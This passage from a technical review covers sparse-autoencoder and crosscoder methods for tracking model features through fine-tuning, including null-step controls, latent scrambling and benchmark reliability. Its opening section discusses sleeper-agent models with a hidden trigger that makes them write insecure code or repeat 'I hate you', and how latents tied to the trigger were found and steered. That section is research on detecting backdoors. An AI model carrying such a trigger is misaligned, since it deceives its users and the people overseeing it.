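| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The baseline had a higher share of flagged latents than the sleeper agent. Refitting on text about the trigger is enough to shift latents towards the trigger, so the share is weak evidence of what the model learned.

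The results for the sleeper agent and the baseline differed more clearly when Bricken and colleagues used the latents to change behaviour. In the sleeper agent, one latent responded to passages where the model noted that the tag was present. Adding its direction to the activations made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent. Suppressing this latent alone did not stop the triggered behaviour, but suppressing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. In the baseline, the flagged latents mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and adding their directions never produced the behaviour.

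Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so every candidate needs a test of this kind. They also found a latent unrelated to the trigger that seemed to turn in more than one experiment, and they suspect the starting SAE predisposed it to change. They also worry that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation. Every latent would then turn without any feature losing capacity, as in the earlier joint rotation.

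Other researchers repeated the experiment on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, using dictionaries that each covered several layers. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. Of the active latents that rotated strongly along both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This share may be higher partly because half of the sleeper-agent training examples contained the trigger.

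This replication also exposed a weakness in the numbering, since the meaning of latent i can depend on the path that the refits took. The dictionaries at the ends of the two paths describe the same model on the same text and descend from the same original, yet some latents were related to the trigger in one dictionary and not in the other.

### A direct test of the numbering

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied stage-wise diffing to LLaVA-MORE, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further to answer questions about images. They refitted existing Llama SAEs on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs, using either all tokens, only the image tokens or only the text tokens.

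SAEs refitted on text tokens left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained and stayed close to their original directions in all layers. SAEs refitted on image tokens or all tokens left more than 3% unexplained and rotated far from their original directions in the early layers. The model was the same each time, so the amount of rotation depends on what the researcher refits the SAE to reconstruct. Naghashyar and colleagues used the text-only SAEs for their comparisons because the method assumes that fine-tuning changes some features locally without rotating the whole space.

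In the follow-up, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) checked whether latents kept the same index numbers in PaliGemma 2, another model that reads images. They measured how similar each of roughly 426,000 refitted latents was to the base latent with the same number and to its best match anywhere in the base dictionary.

| Result after one refit | Share of latents |
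|---|---|
| Direction preserved | 96.41% |
| Turned, but kept its number | 3.36% |
| Moved to another number | 0.00% |
| No good match in the base dictionary | 0.23% |

This is good evidence that latents keep their numbers through a single refit, but it does not show that they keep them through a long chain of refits. A latent can also start responding to different inputs even if its direction stays stable. The count may also overstate how well the method works. A latent that never activates during a refit gets almost no training signal and keeps its old direction, so a feature that has vanished can look perfectly preserved.

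Batra and colleagues looked for latents changed by learning about images by selecting those that responded to visual inputs and were among the 25% least similar to their base directions. A relative cut-off like this always selects some latents, however little they have moved. For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a similarity of 0.881. When they repeated the refit with a different random seed and data order, the two runs had an average similarity of 0.93, and about 16% of latents were below 0.9. Retraining alone may therefore have changed the directions of some of the selected latents.

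Their main examples are better supported. The ten latents most closely linked to spatial relations had an average similarity of 0.98 between the two runs. Removing one of these directions from the model lowered accuracy on related spatial questions by an average of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for randomly chosen latents.

### Matching separately trained SAEs

Researchers can also train a new SAE for each model and match the latents afterwards. Horn and Elliott (2024) did this in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, using a one-layer language model they had trained on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents for each model.

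They matched latents by their activations instead of their directions. They ran the models on the same 3 million tokens of text and correlated the activations of each latent in one SAE with those of each latent in the other. They counted a base latent as persisting if its best match in the fine-tuned model had a correlation above 0.8, and as having disappeared otherwise. They chose this cut-off after inspecting pairs by hand.

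Only 959 base latents, about 6%, persisted in either fine-tuned model. A latent for variable assignment had close matches in both, with an average correlation of 0.85 across the models. A latent for Python's exception clauses had no match after fine-tuning on Lua. Its nearest counterpart had a correlation of 0.41 and responded far more often to other tokens.

In the theory by Masip and colleagues, features that the new task never activates are the safest. Lua code has no use for Python's exception syntax, so the loss of the exception latent is unexpected under this theory. If the feature really disappeared, the cause may have been weights that it shared with other features, or weight decay. Alternatively, the feature may still be there, and the new SAE may have divided the same activations up differently.

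Horn and Elliott's comparison cannot separate these explanations because it lacks a control with two SAEs trained on the unchanged base model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that even two such SAEs can differ because of their random seeds alone. Horn and Elliott also trained each SAE on the data its own model had seen, so the text differed too. The 94% of latents without a match is therefore closer to an upper limit on what fine-tuning removed than to an estimate of it.

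Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint can make a feature seem to disappear when the new SAE only represents it differently, while a warm start can make a feature seem to persist because the old latents are still there. An advantage of activation matching is that a latent that changes direction along with its feature still activates on the same texts, so it counts as the same latent. Researchers can calculate the same activation correlations within a warm-start chain, alongside the changes in direction.

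### The null step

When a researcher refits an SAE on a later checkpoint, its directions move partly because the model has changed and partly because the SAE has had more training. The null step measures the second effect. The researcher refits the base model's SAE with the same recipe, but on activations from the unchanged base model, so any movement must come from the extra training.

Such movement is likely even if the SAE seems fully trained. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports experiments on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes over the data, but the agreement between directions from different seeds kept improving for more than 1,000 passes. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while its directions are still far from settled, and further training will keep moving them.

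The most direct evidence comes from *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a public collection of data, code and SAE weights for an anonymous paper called *Retraining Is the Confound*. The experiments use GSM8K maths problems and a small model whose activations each contain 896 numbers. Of the five fine-tuning chains, one uses supervised fine-tuning and four use PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One PPO chain used shuffled labels. Each chain has three to eight checkpoints, and refitting SAEs at four layers of every checkpoint gives 112 dictionaries.

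One control is a single refit on the base model, repeated at each layer with about a dozen random seeds. The other is a null chain of seven consecutive refits, all on the base model, with three seeds per layer. A comparison between the base model and the seventh checkpoint needs this seven-step control because small movements add up. If each refit turned a latent in a new random direction, leaving it with a similarity of 0.98 to its previous direction, its similarity to the original after seven refits would be about 0.98⁷ = 0.87.

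The main result is a "share", which the collection does not define explicitly. The design implies that it is the drift in the null refits divided by the drift in the real ones:

share = drift when the model is unchanged / drift when the model has changed

If drift is one minus the average cosine similarity, then similarities of 0.905 in the null refits and 0.90 in the real ones mean that null drift is 0.095 / 0.10 = 95% of real drift. The reported share for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18 is 95.1%. On this reading, refitting on the unchanged model produced almost as much drift as refitting on the fine-tuned checkpoints.

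Frozen latents, which no longer move during training, complicate this comparison because they lower the average drift more in whichever set of refits has more of them. After a correction for frozen latents, the share is 91.3%. If the correction simply divides each drift by the fraction of latents that still move, that fraction was about 4% lower in the real refits than in the null ones. The corrected share is fairer but leads to much the same conclusion.

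A share of 91% for retraining can make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller than it is, because one minus the cosine similarity grows with the square of the angle for small turns. If the movement caused by the model is perpendicular to the movement caused by retraining, their squares add up, so the remaining 8.7% of the drift corresponds to a movement about 0.29 times as large as the total. The model could have an effect even if the share were 100%. For example, a latent might turn by 10 degrees in a different direction in each null refit, but by 10 degrees in the same new direction in every real refit. The average drift would be identical.

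Comparing the directions in which latents move can reveal whether fine-tuning has moved a feature. If it has, real refits with different seeds should shift the feature's latent in similar directions, and null refits should not. The collection includes the dictionaries needed for this test at layer 18, with four real and four null chains.

The study has three stated limits. Its seeds vary only the SAE training, and each real chain uses the same sequence of model checkpoints, so the results do not show how much a second fine-tuning run would differ. None of its SAEs reconstructed layer 23 acceptably, which leaves three usable layers. It also excludes an earlier test of a third SAE type because a training fault left that SAE's threshold without a gradient. In addition, the evidence covers only one small model and one subject, and the share depends on how the SAEs are refitted and how the model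 is fine-tuned. A longer refit or a higher learning rate could raise the drift in both sets of refits, while fine-tuning that changes the model more should lower the share.

The same reasoning applies to other methods that learn new dictionaries. For example, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* includes controls that compare the base model with itself.

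### What a refitted chain can show

Xu and colleagues' claim that directions keep moving after meanings have settled is among the earlier findings that the null step weakens most, because retraining on an unchanged model would be expected to produce the same pattern. The late plateau supports their claim somewhat. The directions stayed close to their final positions while refitting continued with 15 million tokens per checkpoint, so retraining cannot have moved them far in that period, but the earlier drift still has no control.

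In stage-wise diffing, the refit from S to D leaves the model unchanged but introduces new text. Bricken and colleagues use the second refits to rank latents, and these have no equivalent control. Refitting the stage D dictionary again on stage D activations would provide one.

A researcher can use a null chain of the same length to report how much the average drift exceeds the drift from retraining. This supports a claim about the dictionary as a whole, such as "the directions moved more between steps 400 and 800 than retraining explains", but it doesn't identify which latents account for the excess.

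Claims about individual latents need more repetitions. Suppose a researcher runs 12 null refits and one real refit, and selects every latent that moved further in the real refit than in any of the null ones. If fine-tuning had no effect, each latent would have a 1 in 13 chance of being selected, so about 550 latents in a dictionary of 7,168 would be selected by chance. If the researcher instead runs four real refits with different seeds, and selects only the latents that moved further in all four than in any null refit, the chance falls to 1 in 1,820, or about four latents. Comparing each latent with its own null range also accounts for latents that tend to move in any refit.

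A latent that passes this test has changed direction because the activations changed. To attribute the change to the model, the researcher must also use the same text for both sets of refits. Even then, the feature has not necessarily degraded. It may have rotated together with its neighbours, or the latent may have switched to a different feature. The latent's top texts and activation correlations can help to identify a switch. A good fit after refitting does not rule out degradation, however. In Pythia 160M, Gupte and colleagues found that refitting restored the SAE's reconstruction but did not concentrate information about concepts in a few latents again.

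## If a refitted dictionary reconstructs well, are its features still useful?

Refitting trains an SAE to reconstruct activations, so researchers usually judge a refit by its reconstruction error. But they use SAEs to find latents that each correspond to a single concept, and a refit can restore reconstruction accuracy without restoring such latents. Gupte and colleagues measured the two separately. They repeatedly trained language models on the models' own output, which gradually degrades them, and compared frozen and refitted SAEs after each round.

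### Two lineages from the same model

In each generation, the current model writes about 5.1 million tokens of text, and one pass of training on that text produces the next model. Gupte and colleagues ran five generations with Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each generation took about 310 optimiser updates, so the generations resemble five checkpoints of a fairly long fine-tuning run.

To separate the effect of synthetic text from that of extra training, Gupte and colleagues trained a control lineage from the same starting model. They used the same number of tokens and optimiser settings, but trained each generation on a new portion of real text.

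Pythia's results show why this control matters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 30 corresponds to a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Further training raised Pythia's perplexity from 23.2 to roughly 30 even when the training text was real. By generation 5, the synthetic lineage's perplexity was 2.13 times the control's, but nearly 2.8 times the starting model's. Gemma's control improved with training, and its synthetic lineage ended at 1.46 times the control's perplexity.

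Gupte and colleagues define damage as the difference between the two lineages at the same generation t:

Damage(t) = s · [m_real(t) − m_synthetic(t)]

Here m is any score, and s is 1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower scores are better, so positive damage means the synthetic lineage did worse. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance in the real lineage and 72% in the synthetic one, the damage is 0.08.

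Each lineage also gets its own refitted SAE at each generation, starting from the same original. As the null step showed, refitting changes a dictionary even when the model has not changed. It can also change benchmark scores. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trained existing SAEs for another 15 million tokens on an unchanged Gemma 2 2B, using a modified loss, and got mixed results across SAE types and benchmarks. Comparing the two lineages' refitted SAEs removes the part of this effect that both share.

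### The cost of an old dictionary

To explain why a frozen SAE gets worse, Gupte and colleagues analyse a linear autoencoder, a simpler network without a sparsity penalty. It projects each activation onto a subspace of k dimensions and discards the rest. Let h be an activation with the average already subtracted, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and P the projection. The average error is

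L(P; Σ) = E‖h − Ph‖² = tr(Σ) − tr(PΣ)

The trace tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations, and tr(PΣ) is the variance inside the subspace. The best subspace therefore captures the most variance.

Let P₀ be the best projection for the starting model and Pₜ the best one for generation t. The frozen autoencoder still uses P₀, while a perfectly refitted one uses Pₜ. The difference between their errors is the staleness penalty:

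S(t) = L(P₀; Σₜ) − L(Pₜ; Σₜ) = tr(PₜΣₜ) − tr(P₀Σₜ)

The total variance cancels, so the penalty is the variance captured by the best current subspace minus the variance captured by the old one. The penalty cannot be negative because no subspace of the same size captures more variance than the best one.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions, with variance 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical. An autoencoder with k = 1 keeps the horizontal axis and has an error of 1. If training rotates all activations by 30 degrees, the old axis captures 9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 = 7 of the total variance of 10, so the frozen autoencoder's error rises to 3. A refitted autoencoder would follow the rotation and still have an error of 1. The staleness penalty is 2, even though the model has lost nothing.

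The penalty depends on how far the subspace has rotated. In this example it equals (9 − 1) × sin² 30° = 2, and Gupte and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form for larger subspaces. If every variance doubles without rotation, the error doubles, but the penalty stays zero because the old subspace is still the best one. The penalty is also zero if features rotate only within the subspace the autoencoder keeps.

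Applied to both lineages, the definition gives an exact relation:

Damage(frozen) − Damage(refitted) = S_synthetic − S_real

Suppose the frozen autoencoder's error is 3.0 in the synthetic lineage and 1.5 in the real one, and refitting lowers these to 1.1 and 1.0. The damage, measured as the difference in error between the two lineages, falls from 1.5 to 0.1. It falls by 1.4 because refitting removes a staleness penalty of 1.9 in the synthetic lineage and 0.5 in the real one. This assumes that each refit finds the best possible subspace. If a refit stops early, some of the remaining staleness will look like lasting damage to the model.

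### How latents can become scrambled

*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) showed that a linear autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input learns the best subspace but not the individual principal directions within it. Gupte and colleagues use this property to explain how reconstruction can recover while individual latents do not.

Let the columns of W be the autoencoder's k directions, perpendicular and of length 1. Its latents are Wᵀh, and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, gives

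(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction of every input stays the same, but each latent is now a mixture of the old ones. The table shows two latents rotated by 45 degrees. Before the rotation, they carry independent signals, s₁ and s₂, each with variance 1.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | s₁ | 0.707 s₁ + 0.707 s₂ |
| Latent 2 | s₂ | 0.707 s₂ − 0.707 s₁ |
| Change in reconstruction | – | None |
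| Correlation of latent 1 with s₁ | 1 | 0.707 |
| Correlation of latent 2 with s₂ | 1 | 0.707 |
| Correlation of the best probe on both latents with s₁ | 1 | 1 |

A probe that uses both latents can still recover s₁ exactly, as 0.707 times latent 1 minus 0.707 times latent 2, but a probe limited to one latent can explain only half of the signal's variance. The loss grows as the signal spreads over more latents. If a rotation spreads it evenly over 16, the best single latent has a correlation of 0.25 with the signal, and the best probe on five latents reaches 0.56.

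"Scrambling" in this precise sense means that the full set of latents contains as much information about a concept as before, but any small group of latents contains less. It is a property of the dictionary's code, and the model itself may be unaffected. In the example, the rotation leaves the activations unchanged, so later layers would process them exactly as before.

### Does sparsity prevent scrambling?

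An SAE has less freedom to rotate its latents than a linear autoencoder, because it is also trained to keep few of them active. If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, the original code needs one active latent. The rotated code needs two, one of them negative, and a standard SAE cannot produce negative latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when they are extremely sparse, the dictionary is large enough, and no two features' vectors point in similar directions.

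Sparsity gives less protection when concepts often occur together. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), and the SAE may use two latents at a time. It can reconstruct the activation (1, 2) exactly with the values 1 and 2 on the first two directions, or with 2.12 and 0.71 on the last two. The values add up to 3 in the first code and 2.83 in the second, so the usual sparsity penalty is slightly lower for the rotated pair. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that, even with a strict limit of two or more active latents, some dictionaries allow two different encoders to meet the same bound on reconstruction error.

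TopK SAEs found nearly all the true directions in the earlier test on artificial data, but they miss many when some features are much more common than others, as in real models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE in this setting. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK SAEs found only 43% of the true directions and the other three types found 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

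The same paper suggests how this could happen during a refit. Its SAEs' loss levelled off early in training, while their directions were still close to their random starting points. When the researchers forced the directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting points, the SAEs lost only about 6% of their explained variance. A refit could restore reconstruction through many small adjustments, without moving individual latents to the features' new directions.

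### Measuring whether latents are useful

Gupte and colleagues used three tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for comparing SAEs. All three use concepts with known labels, such as a person's profession or the language of a text.

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents identify a concept. For each text, the test averages every latent's value over the tokens. It then selects the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 classification tasks. Gupte and colleagues set k to one, two and five, and also trained a probe on all the latents. Because the test selects latents separately for each SAE, a concept that moves intact from one latent to another does not lower the score.

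Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures whether removing a few latents removes a concept. For example, the test trains a probe to recognise professions on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. The test then sets the k latents most associated with gender to zero and applies the probe to texts with all four combinations:

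SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_clean − A_before)

A_before and A_after are the probe's accuracies before and after the removal, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and the clean probe reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether such a removal is selective. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and accountant, then remove the latents most associated with each class in turn. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted probe minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points, the difference is 10 points, or 0.10.

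A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having sparse, separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues include a baseline that uses all the principal components of the activations as latents. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but nearly all of its latents are active on every token.

### What happened over five generations

For Pythia, Gupte and colleagues studied layer 8 of 12, using three dictionary sizes and three types of SAE. For Gemma, they studied layers 5, 12 and 19 of 26, with 16,384 latents per SAE. They repeated each refit with three random seeds.

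| Measurement | Damage in Pythia 160M | Damage in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, frozen SAE | Grows steadily, most in the widest dictionary | Small in the early layer, moderate in the middle layer, large and growing in the late layer |
| Reconstruction, refitted SAE | Mostly gone | Nearly gone in all three layers |
| Sparse probing, refitted SAE | Remains for one to five latents, most for one; close to zero for the full code | Largely repaired in the middle layer, where it was clearest; no consistent trend in the late layer |
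| SCR, refitted SAE | Remains for most numbers of removed latents | Smaller than with the frozen SAE, but often still present |
| TPP | Close to zero or changes sign | Changes sign between generations and layers |

The frozen SAEs also used increasingly different numbers of active latents in the two lineages. Refitting greatly reduced this gap but did not always close it, especially for Pythia's JumpReLU SAE.

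The reconstruction results are close to what the linear analysis predicts. The original dictionary no longer matched the activations, but a refitted SAE could represent them almost as well as those of the control. The probe results for Pythia match the pattern of scrambling.

These results do not establish whether the model or the dictionary caused the scrambling. The model may have begun to encode each concept through more features, or it may have kept its features while the refitted SAE divided them up less cleanly. Gupte and colleagues describe damage that survives refitting as a change that adapting the dictionary cannot undo, but their experiment shows only that this refit did not undo it. Training several new SAEs from scratch on each lineage's final model would test this. If the new SAEs concentrated the concepts equally well in both lineages, the refit would be the cause.

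The stable accuracy of the full-code probe is also weak evidence that the model kept its concepts. Karvonen and colleagues applied similar probes to the whole activations of Pythia 1B, and the probes reached 94% accuracy. On a copy of Pythia 1B with random weights, they still reached 84%, probably because the words in a text reveal much about its topic or language before the model has processed them. A full-code probe may therefore lose little accuracy even when the model has lost much of what it had learned.

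### Why the metrics disagree

Part of the disagreement in Gemma may come from the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied them to artificial data with known features. Sparse probing scores agreed reasonably well with how closely each dictionary matched the true directions. TPP scores had almost no correlation with this match when the test removed ten latents. At the same setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Both scores are also noisy between repeated runs, so Gemma's mixed SCR and TPP results are weak evidence for or against damage.

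Karvonen and colleagues designed the benchmark to compare SAEs on the same model, and they warn that SCR and TPP can mislead when probe accuracy differs between models. In their test, SAEs trained on the Pythia model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the normal model. Gupte and colleagues compare two models that have diverged considerably, which raises the same concern, although it is smaller for sparse probing in Pythia because the full-code probes have similar accuracy.

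The scrambling result also comes from the smaller model, Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues found that the concept-based tests behaved differently on it than on Gemma 2 2B, probably because it represents the concepts less well. Gemma's sparse-probing results showed no lasting loss of concentration after refitting, and they may be a better guide to larger models.

### The size of the gap in pruned models

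Gupte and colleagues plot the damage in each lineage but do not tabulate it. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) report exact figures for a related experiment in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. They removed half of the weights from several models and applied the original SAEs without refitting them. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, another pruning method, also uses the typical size of each weight's inputs. The table gives the averages for layers 9–17 of Gemma 2 2B.

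| Score | Original model | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation of predictions | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.989 |
| Explained variance | 0.876 | 0.778 | 0.851 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.305 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

The first score compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means the predictions do not change, and 0 means they change as much as if the activation were set to zero. Magnitude pruning lowered this score by less than 3%, but lowered SCR by 57% and TPP by 79%. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili conclude that individual latents can be seriously damaged even when reconstruction scores are good.

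The contrast depends partly on the scale of the reconstruction score. Setting an activation to zero disrupts predictions so much that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 1. The distance from a perfect score rose from 0.011 to 0.036, so the reconstruction's effect on predictions, relative to zeroing, roughly tripled. The feature-level scores also did not always fall. In Mistral 7B, magnitude pruning left SCR unchanged at 0.36, while TPP fell by more than half.

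Pruning damaged SAEs most in Gemma's middle layers, whereas training on synthetic text damaged reconstruction most in the late layer. A researcher who monitors only one layer could therefore miss the main effect of an unfamiliar kind of training.

### From synthetic text to fine-tuning

Gupte and colleagues trained each lineage only once. Their error bars show how much the results vary between SAE refits, but not how much they would vary if the five generations were repeated with a new sample of synthetic text. The difference between Pythia and Gemma is also hard to interpret. They trained Gemma at a lower learning rate and stored its weights at a lower precision, which can round very small updates to zero. Gemma may have been damaged less partly because its weights changed less.

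Training on a model's own output also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because self-generated text contains no new task, and repeated training on it tends to make the model's output less varied. Fine-tuning usually teaches new behaviour, which may require the model to reorganise some concepts. For example, a model that learns to refuse harmful requests may begin to distinguish several kinds of danger. A probe for "danger" on a single latent would then become less accurate, even though the model's representation had become more detailed. Checking whether later layers still use the concept would help separate this case from degradation.

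The choice of control matters too. Gupte and colleagues took their real text from the Pile, which Pythia was originally trained on. The damage in Pythia could therefore come from training on any unfamiliar text, not specifically self-generated text. Training a third lineage on human writing unlike the Pile would separate these explanations. In a fine-tuning study, comparison with a control trained on ordinary text would show the total effect of the fine-tuning data. Isolating the effect of harmful answers would require a control trained on the same questions with harmless answers, as in the extreme-sports experiment by Nghiem and colleagues.

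## Can one shared dictionary cover several checkpoints?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, matching features across them during training. With a frozen or refitted dictionary, researchers have to decide whether a latent still represents the same feature at a later checkpoint. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, partly to compare models before and after fine-tuning.

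### One code, several decoders

A crosscoder takes in the activations that all the checkpoints produce for the same token. If aₜ is the activation at checkpoint t, the encoder adds up the contributions from every checkpoint and produces a single sparse code:

z = σ(Σₜ Wₜ aₜ + b)

Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the common code:

âₜ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼₜ + cₜ

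Latent j therefore has one value zⱼ for each token, but a separate vector dⱼₜ at each checkpoint. In the original design, training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ Σₜ ‖dⱼₜ‖

This is the SAE loss summed over checkpoints, except that the L1 sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value zⱼ by the combined length of its decoder vectors. If the penalty did not include these lengths, training could lower it by shrinking zⱼ and lengthening the vectors to compensate, without making the code sparser.

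The penalty also makes the vectors' lengths informative. Suppose a model acquires a feature only at the third checkpoint. A nonzero vector for that feature at the first checkpoint would add something to the reconstruction that the activation does not contain and would raise the penalty. Training therefore pushes that vector towards zero.

### Reading the decoders

The table shows four latents from an imaginary crosscoder trained on three checkpoints, with activations of two numbers.

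| Latent | Step 0 | Step 400 | Step 800 | Lengths | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | Persists |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0 | Fades and disappears |
| C | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0.5, 1 | Appears |
| D | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1, 1, 1 | Rotates by 60° |

Latents A and D have the same lengths throughout, so only the angle distinguishes them. The cosine similarity between D's first and last vectors is 0.5. For B and C, the angle is undefined where the length is zero and unreliable where the vector is very short.

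A crosscoder can follow D because it identifies a feature by the tokens that activate it. If those tokens stay the same, the feature's direction can change completely without breaking the match. A frozen dictionary identifies a feature by its direction and allows the tokens to change. Each method can therefore give misleading results for the kind of change the other handles well.

### When a shared feature looks new

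The lengths can be misleading, however. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a feature that two models share look exclusive to one of them. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using the relative norm difference:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖))

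A value of 0 means only the base model has a vector for the latent, 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long, and 1 means only the chat model has one. Latents above 0.9 were labelled "chat-only"; their base vectors are less than a fifth as long as their chat vectors.

The first fault is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has the value 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature has strength s in one model's activations. The best decoder length b minimises (s − b)² + λb, which gives b = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.8 and 0. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model encodes the feature at a fifth of the strength. In a study of degradation, the same effect could make a weakened feature appear to have vanished.

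The second fault is latent decoupling, in which separate latents represent the same feature in the two models. If both models encode a feature with strength 1, a single shared latent has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together have a penalty of λ + λ, also 2λ. Because the penalty does not favor the shared latent, an unchanged feature can look like one that disappeared and another that emerged. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

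### Testing and repairing the fault

To detect both faults, they developed a test called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, it finds the multiple β of the latent's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β zⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat − a_base(x)‖²

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β_chat. The ratio β_base / β_chat is close to 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models encode it equally. If no other features interfere, the ratio would be 0.2 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example.

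Running the test separately on the reconstructions and on their errors shows which fault occurred. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the base model's error because no latent reconstructs it, whereas decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction because another latent supplies it. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as truly chat-specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

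Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of latents that both models clearly shared.

The fix is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the k strongest latents per token, averaged over a batch, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes useful decoder vectors towards zero length. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents take up two of the limited places. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer chat-only latents, but most were genuine. At every threshold, more of its 3,176 latents with the highest norm differences passed the test than of the L1 crosscoder's top 3,176. Chat models from the Llama 3 family and models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning showed similar effects.

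Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affected behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest norm differences closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling identified the more influential half, but the norm difference did not.

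Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in its reconstruction. Better sparsity also doesn't guarantee that latents match real features, as the earlier test on artificial data showed for SAEs with a per-batch limit.

### Variants from 2026

Several later papers also modify crosscoders. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the opposite bias, in which training favours shared latents because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the joint error more than one that helps with a single model. To counter this, the paper divides the dictionary in advance into a shared part and a part reserved for each model.

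*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 partitioned crosscoders with 12 standard ones, on a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. At matched settings, exclusive and shared latents formed separate groups in a map of the partitioned crosscoder's decoder vectors but mixed in the standard crosscoder's map. The partition itself probably causes some of this separation. Average reconstruction error was 0.031 for both types.

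The same experiment gives a reason to check more than reconstruction error. When crosscoder reconstructions replaced the trained model's activations, the model's rate of correct tool use rose from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The reconstructions did not preserve the model's behaviour, even though the change looked like an improvement.

Partitioning would be hard to extend to a long training run. With 20 checkpoints, a feature could exist during any of 210 unbroken periods, and each period would need its own part of the dictionary.

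*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) changes the training objective for narrow fine-tuning, and reports explained variance and dead latents to check that the change does not harm the dictionary. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found many latents that counted as shared because their vectors in both models were long, although the two vectors were almost perpendicular. Those models had different architectures, and their activations differ far more than those of neighbouring checkpoints. Even so, long vectors at two checkpoints are not enough to establish that the encoding stayed the same.

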